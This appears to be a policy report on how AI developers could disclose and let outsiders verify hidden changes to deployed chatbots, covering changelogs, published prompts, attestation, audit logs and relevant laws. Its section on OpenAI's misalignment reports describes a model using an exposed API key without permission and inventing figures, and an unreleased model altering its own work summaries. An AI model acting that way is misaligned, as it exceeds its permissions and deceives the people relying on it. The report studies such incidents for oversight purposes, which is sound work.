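Developers could publish test results alongside the entries. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub shows how often its models make things up or produce harmful content, and how often attempts to get round their safeguards succeed. System cards give such results at launch, whereas OpenAI said it would update the hub periodically, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Periodic results could reveal that a model had become worse at something. To help outsiders assess a particular correction, they would have to identify the versions tested and include results from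 before and after the change.

### Published system prompts

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can compare versions line by line. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps in its documentation. A published prompt gives outsiders something a changelog entry can't, because they can run the old and new wording through the API and measure the difference themselves.

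Neither company's files cover everything the model receives. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API, and they have left out the instructions that describe the model's tools. xAI's files apparently lacked the instructions that the company blamed for Grok's July 2025 posts. Claude Code, unusually, runs on the customer's computer and sends its prompt from there, so the few users determined enough to intercept the prompt can compare it with last week's.

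Even a complete prompt explains only part of what users see. When Wang and colleagues added circulating prompts to the APIs of several chatbots, the gap between API and website barely narrowed. Publishing the prompt would settle arguments about particular instructions, such as the one that protected Musk and Trump from criticism, but it would do little to explain why a chatbot has become worse at arithmetic.

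Developers usually keep a prompt secret because publishing it would help people get round its rules. That reason is fairly weak, since users have repeatedly extracted prompts anyway. A developer could publish the prompt with any sensitive line blacked out, and a mark showing that the line exists and when it last changed.

### Notice to the person affected

Anthropic now tells Fable 5 users when Opus 4.8 has answered instead, and its API returns a reason for a refusal. No other practice in this section reaches people who don't read documentation.

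Such notices suit interventions that affect only some requests. New weights affect every answer, so a note under each one would soon become meaningless. A single message when the change takes effect works better. Anthropic used one for the lower effort setting in Claude Code. The wording still matters, because that message did not mention the small loss of quality the company had measured.

Immediate notice can help people probe a safeguard, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding one. A developer could reduce this problem by reporting totals later, for example by telling an account holder at the end of the month that a safeguard had altered 7 of her 3,200 answers. She would know to recheck her work, but someone trying different wordings would not learn which attempt had succeeded. Late notice is better than none, although she may already have relied on one of the altered answers.

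### Access to log probabilities

Log probabilities make cheap, sensitive monitoring possible. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could get them from every xAI model on OpenRouter, from several OpenAI models and from many open-weight models, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Developers have a security reason to withhold log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues note that other researchers have used them to reconstruct the text a model had received, which could include a secret prompt. Others have recovered a closed model's internal width and the layer that turns its calculations into token scores.

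A compromise would be to return log probabilities only for the first token of the response to a few fixed test prompts. Chauvin and colleagues needed only the letter "x" as a prompt. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to an unchanged model, so outsiders would have to rely on its good faith. But for most of the changes discussed so far, there was no sign that the company was trying to defeat a monitor. A fixed test would be enough to detect those changes, though it would not show what had changed.

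### Proof of which model answered

Stronger methods would let customers check the served model without trusting the developer's word. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves a statement true without revealing the data behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that doesn't reveal the weights but won't match them if they are changed. The developer can then prove that a given answer came from the committed weights.

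These proofs are slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and the largest current models are probably far bigger. The method also needs arithmetic that gives exactly the same result every time, which live serving software does not provide.

Customers would not need a proof for every answer, though. They could pick requests at random after receiving the answers, so that the developer could not prepare for the check. Suppose a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests and customers demanded proofs for 60 of them. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be

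1 − 0.95^60,

or about 95%. For an intervention as rare as the one Anthropic planned for Fable 5, they would need about 10,000 proofs.

The other method, remote attestation, uses hardware. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips, can run software in a protected area and sign a statement of what they have loaded. The signature uses a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, so the customer trusts the manufacturer and not the AI company. A 2024 benchmark study of Nvidia's chips found that using the protected area slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7%.

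Apple already uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its devices. It publishes a log of the software it approves for those servers, and an iPhone sends data only to a server that can show it is running software in the log. Apple built this to protect privacy, but outsiders can also use the log to see when Apple changes the software.

An AI company that runs its own servers can physically tamper with the hardware. In 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from protected systems by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory, an attack they called TEE.fail. Regular inspections of the data centre would make such tampering harder.

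Neither method shows why the developer made a change. If the developer included a hidden safeguard in the committed or attested version from the start, both methods would confirm it along with everything else. An auditor would have to read the code once to learn what the proof covers.

### Confidential logs and delayed publication

Some details of a correction, such as the exact threshold of a filter for weapons-related questions, would help attackers. A developer could record these details in a confidential log and let auditors read it. None of the developers' documentation described so far gives auditors a complete log of this kind.

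Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US Food and Drug Administration's scheme for medical device software that uses machine learning. Before approval, the maker sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will make them safely, and afterwards it monitors the product's performance. The regulator therefore knows in advance what kinds of update to expect. A chatbot's developer could do the same for routine filter adjustments, though not for an emergency repair.

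A company that keeps a confidential log of corrections could rewrite it before auditors see it. To make any rewriting detectable, the company can publish a hash of each entry on the day it makes the correction. It adds random characters to the entry before hashing, so that nobody can work out a short entry by trying likely wordings. When the company later releases the entry and the random characters, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text is unchanged.

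The company might also leave changes out of the log. An auditor could pick 30 changes at random from the software that installs updates and look for each one in the log. If the company had omitted one change in ten, the auditor would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one omission.

Such a log could show whether visible corrections outnumber hidden ones, at least for one company. Suppose a developer publishes the hashes of 120 corrections in a year and discloses 30 of them at the time to the people affected. Outsiders would then know that 90 were hidden when they took effect, without reading the secret entries. Auditors would have to confirm that the company had classified its changes honestly and had not combined several corrections into one entry.

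Most secrets can then be published after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company could likewise announce a change to a safeguard on the day it happens and publish the explanation 90 days later. This delay is acceptable because the deadline is fixed. A company that could wait until it considered the risk to have passed would never publish some explanations.

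### OpenAI's reports of misalignment

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a procedure for reporting misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour that does not match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports on its models' behaviour. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures found an exposed API key and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. In another, OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

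Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said that its agents' breach of Hugging Face's systems during a test in the summer would have been a complex case. The deadlines therefore don't apply to the kind of case in which outsiders most need prompt information.

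Still, six days would be a great improvement on OpenAI's recent delays. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six incidents to October 2025, eleven months before the report, and another to April 2026. That article describes all six as previously unreported, but Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* notes that OpenAI employees had already described one at a conference.

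The procedure discloses failures, and it covers fixes only as part of the report on a failure. Each report is supposed to include what OpenAI will do next to reduce the problem. But TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI as intending to publish "even when we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behavior". That is the right choice for speed, but the fix may come after the report. None of the published descriptions mentions a second notice saying when and in which version the fix took effect. The procedure also does not apply if OpenAI makes a chatbot friendlier or tightens a filter without a prior incident. Several of the six cases involved unreleased models, and retraining one of those does not correct a system that people already use.

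*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems on seven points, including who submits reports, who receives them and whether anyone enforces reporting. OpenAI's staff submit the reports and decide which to publish, and nobody outside the company can compel a report. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It also says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, which could at least ask questions about them.

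The company warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. They have the same limitation as any list of known corrections.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and codes often require a developer to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, without defining how large such a change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would make the duty more specific.

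| Trigger | Example | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of benchmarks move past a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
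| Component | The developer changes a system prompt, classifier, search source, route, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The 100-word cap in Claude Code was a change to a system prompt, so the component trigger would have applied whatever effect the cap had. The drift trigger would probably have applied too, since shorter replies are easy to measure. Whether the capability trigger applied would have depended on its threshold, because Anthropic's wider tests showed a drop of 3%.

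The component trigger is the most useful for finding hidden corrections because it doesn't require judging whether a change matters, which OpenAI misjudged with GPT-4o. But Abraham and Bucknall's list of components leaves out the weights, so a developer that retrains a model under the same name has to disclose this only if one of the other two triggers applies. OpenAI's own tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and a fixed set of tests might well have missed it too. Adding weights to the list would make developers disclose such retraining, with little extra work.

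Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and Abraham and Bucknall describe theirs as illustrative. Scores also vary by chance, so a workable rule has to fix the size of the test as well as the threshold. Suppose a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, and the rule applies when its score moves by more than three points. If the developer uses 500 fresh questions before an update and another 500 after it, an unchanged model would trigger the rule about one time in four. With 10,000 questions each time, it would almost never do so.

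A developer could also make a large change in small steps. Five updates that each lower a score by two points would never trigger a three-point rule, although together they lower it by ten. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last one the developer fully evaluated, not with the one just before it.

Abraham and Bucknall also warn that once developers know which tests count, they may keep those results steady while the model drifts in other ways. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders questions that the developer has not seen, but admit that neither would fully solve the problem. The component trigger is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not depend on a test.

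Most of the reporting burden would come from that trigger. A company that adjusts its filters 40 times a week would have to log about 2,000 changes a year. Recording them should take little extra work, since a careful company needs such records to undo its own mistakes. Reading them is harder, and most users would not try. To address this, the company could keep a complete log for software and auditors, and separately notify users of changes that affect how they rely on the system. A company may already retest after a change. A submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, apparently from OpenAI, says that changes to infrastructure or application code may prompt new adversarial tests.

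Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because the triggers would raise costs, expose them to more audits and reduce the freedom that silent updates give them. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on changes. Those industries usually change their products far less often than an AI company changes a prompt, so the comparison supports having such rules more than it supports any particular deadline. The proposal also fits open-weight models poorly, because the developer cannot know what others have done to its model after downloading it.

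### Protection for people who test

A duty to disclose would be less useful if outsiders could not check the disclosures. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period.

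The condition about commercial purpose would exclude some of those best placed to detect changes. Project VAIL, for example, sells monitoring, and its Stability Monitor detected Parasail's switch to another hardware provider. A better test might be whether someone uses the results to build a competing model, which is what most restrictive contracts are supposed to prevent.

If testers had to notify a company before a test, it could recognise their requests and treat them differently. Notice after the test but before publication would let the company correct errors without influencing the answers.

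Some companies already allow limited testing. The submission to the OECD's pilot states that good-faith security researchers may test the company's systems through a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. But the company writes the rules, and a researcher checking whether a chatbot's political answers have shifted is not looking for a security flaw. Legal protection would also not stop a company from closing a tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protection against that too.

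### What the laws require

Several existing legal duties can apply after a model's release. Lawmakers wrote most of them for dangerous models or regulated uses, and few apply to an ordinary correction.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | Who receives the information | Applies from | Would a prompt or classifier edit count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose | Whoever carries out the new assessment, and authorities on request | December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, if it meets that test |
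| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Outdated documentation or, for the most powerful models, a change that undermines the case for their safety | The EU's AI Office, and companies that build on the model | August 2025 | A classifier edit sometimes, a prompt edit rarely |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model, or a critical safety incident | The public for models, the state's emergency office for incidents | January 2026 | Probably not |
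| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | The public and a new state office | January 2027 | Probably not |
| US federal rules on AI neutrality | A government contract | The agency that buys the system | Guidance of December 2025 | The prompt may count at purchase, later edits only if the contract covers them |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's clearest rule on changes applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices. The maker must assess such a system before selling it. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the maker must assess it again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. An edit to a prompt or classifier could meet this test, because the rule applies to the whole system.

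If a hospital's symptom checker counted as high-risk, an unplanned instruction that made it overlook heart attacks would almost certainly fall under the rule, but one that made it recommend a pharmacist more often probably would not. A change that the maker had planned in its first assessment would also fall outside the rule, even if patients noticed a difference. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore call the rule too coarse to ensure that users learn of every update that affects how they should rely on a system.

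General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude come under separate rules in the EU AI Act. Their developers must keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the AI Office on request, and provide information about the models to companies that build on them. For models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. None of these rules requires developers to publish a log of changes to their models.

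The European Commission's guidelines treat a model retrained by its original developer as the same model, so a correction through retraining does not create a new model with a new set of duties. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, which hardly any correction would approach. Abraham and Bucknall, who link this threshold to Article 25 of the Act, point out that it mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address most changes to prompts, filters or routes. Their capability trigger would lead to a full re-evaluation under Article 55 and possibly to reconsidering classification under Article 25.

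The voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report includes the system prompt and describes how versions of the model differ in their measures to limit serious risks. Companies must update it if they have reason to think a change has materially undermined its conclusions. Loosening a classifier for biological weapons could require an update, but capping the length of replies would not. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter.

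This is the closest equivalent in current law to a confidential change log. But the AI Office receives a report on each model rather than a record of each edit, and the public receives at most a summary.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not set how large a modification must be to count as substantial. Large developers must explain how they decide this in a published safety framework, so each company in effect sets its own threshold.

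The law defines a frontier model as a trained model, not the product around it, so a new system prompt or a tighter classifier probably does not create a modified version. If such a change removed a protection against catastrophic risk that the company had described in its framework, the company might have to revise the framework. It must publish material revisions, with its reasons, within 30 days. Californians can therefore expect a large developer to explain material changes to its safety policy, but not most changes to its system's behaviour.

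The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Flattery and political bias do not count as critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, reporting on models and changing the framework.

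The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The shorter deadline will help with emergencies but won't make ordinary corrections easier to assess.

#### Federal purchases

The US federal rules come closer to the problem of hidden corrections because they distinguish visible from hidden influence on a model's answers. An executive order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle says developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

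A vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies in December 2025 how to put this into their contracts. Unless the contract requires the vendor to report edits made after the sale, the agency may hold an outdated copy of the prompt. The vendor discloses this information to the agency, so the public may never see it, and the rules do not apply to the versions that everyone else uses.

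### The practices and duties applied to three cases

The GPT-4o update, the Grok prompt edits and Fable 5's hidden safeguard show where each practice would have worked. Most of the laws were not in force when the first two happened, so they are applied here as if they had been.

Comparing versions would not have exposed the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic included it from the first day. Outsiders could have learned of it only through a disclosure at launch, a notice on affected answers or an auditor with access to the system. xAI said staff twice edited Grok's prompt without permission. If so, a manual changelog would have failed, since someone who skips the review will probably skip the log too. Software that records every edit automatically would not have that weakness. For GPT-4o, a log or hash would have had to cover the weights.

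OpenAI's misalignment procedure would fit only one of the cases, the flattery. The flattery went against OpenAI's published standard, so it could have led to a report, although only after the update had gone wrong. The other two systems were not misaligned in OpenAI's sense, because Grok was apparently following instructions someone gave it and Fable 5 was working as Anthropic intended.

In the table, a change is "known" if outsiders would have learned of it promptly, "explained" if they would have learned its purpose, and "checkable" if they could have tested the company's account. Each row shows the result if the company had applied the practice fully and honestly.

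| Practice or duty | GPT-4o update | Grok prompt edits | Fable 5 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes for weights and prompts | Known, not explained | Known, not explained | Not known |
| Changelog covering the whole system | Known and explained, hard to check | Known if software records every edit, hard to check | Known and explained at launch, hard to check |
| Complete system prompts with their history | Not known | Known and checkable, not always explained | Not known, unless it used the published prompt |
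| Notice at the point of use | Known through a one-time message, briefly explained | Not known if staff bypassed review | Known to those affected, briefly explained, partly checkable |
| Log probabilities | Known if available for the ChatGPT version, not explained | Known if available for the version on X, not explained | Not known |
| Hardware proof covering weights and prompts | Known and checkable, not explained | Known and checkable, not explained | Not known |
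| Confidential log with audits | Known, explained and checkable, for auditors only | Known, explained and checkable, for auditors only | Known, explained and checkable, for auditors only |
| Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers | Known only if the drift test caught it | Known and explained after the reporting period | No trigger, because it was there at launch |
| Misalignment reports like OpenAI's | Failure explained afterwards | Not covered | Not covered |
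| EU AI Act and code of practice | Regulator might learn later, public probably not | Regulator might learn later, public probably not | Regulator might learn at launch, users not told |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably not known | Not known | Report due at launch, no notice to those affected |
| US federal purchasing rules | Not covered | Known to an agency at most, if its contract covered edits | Not covered |
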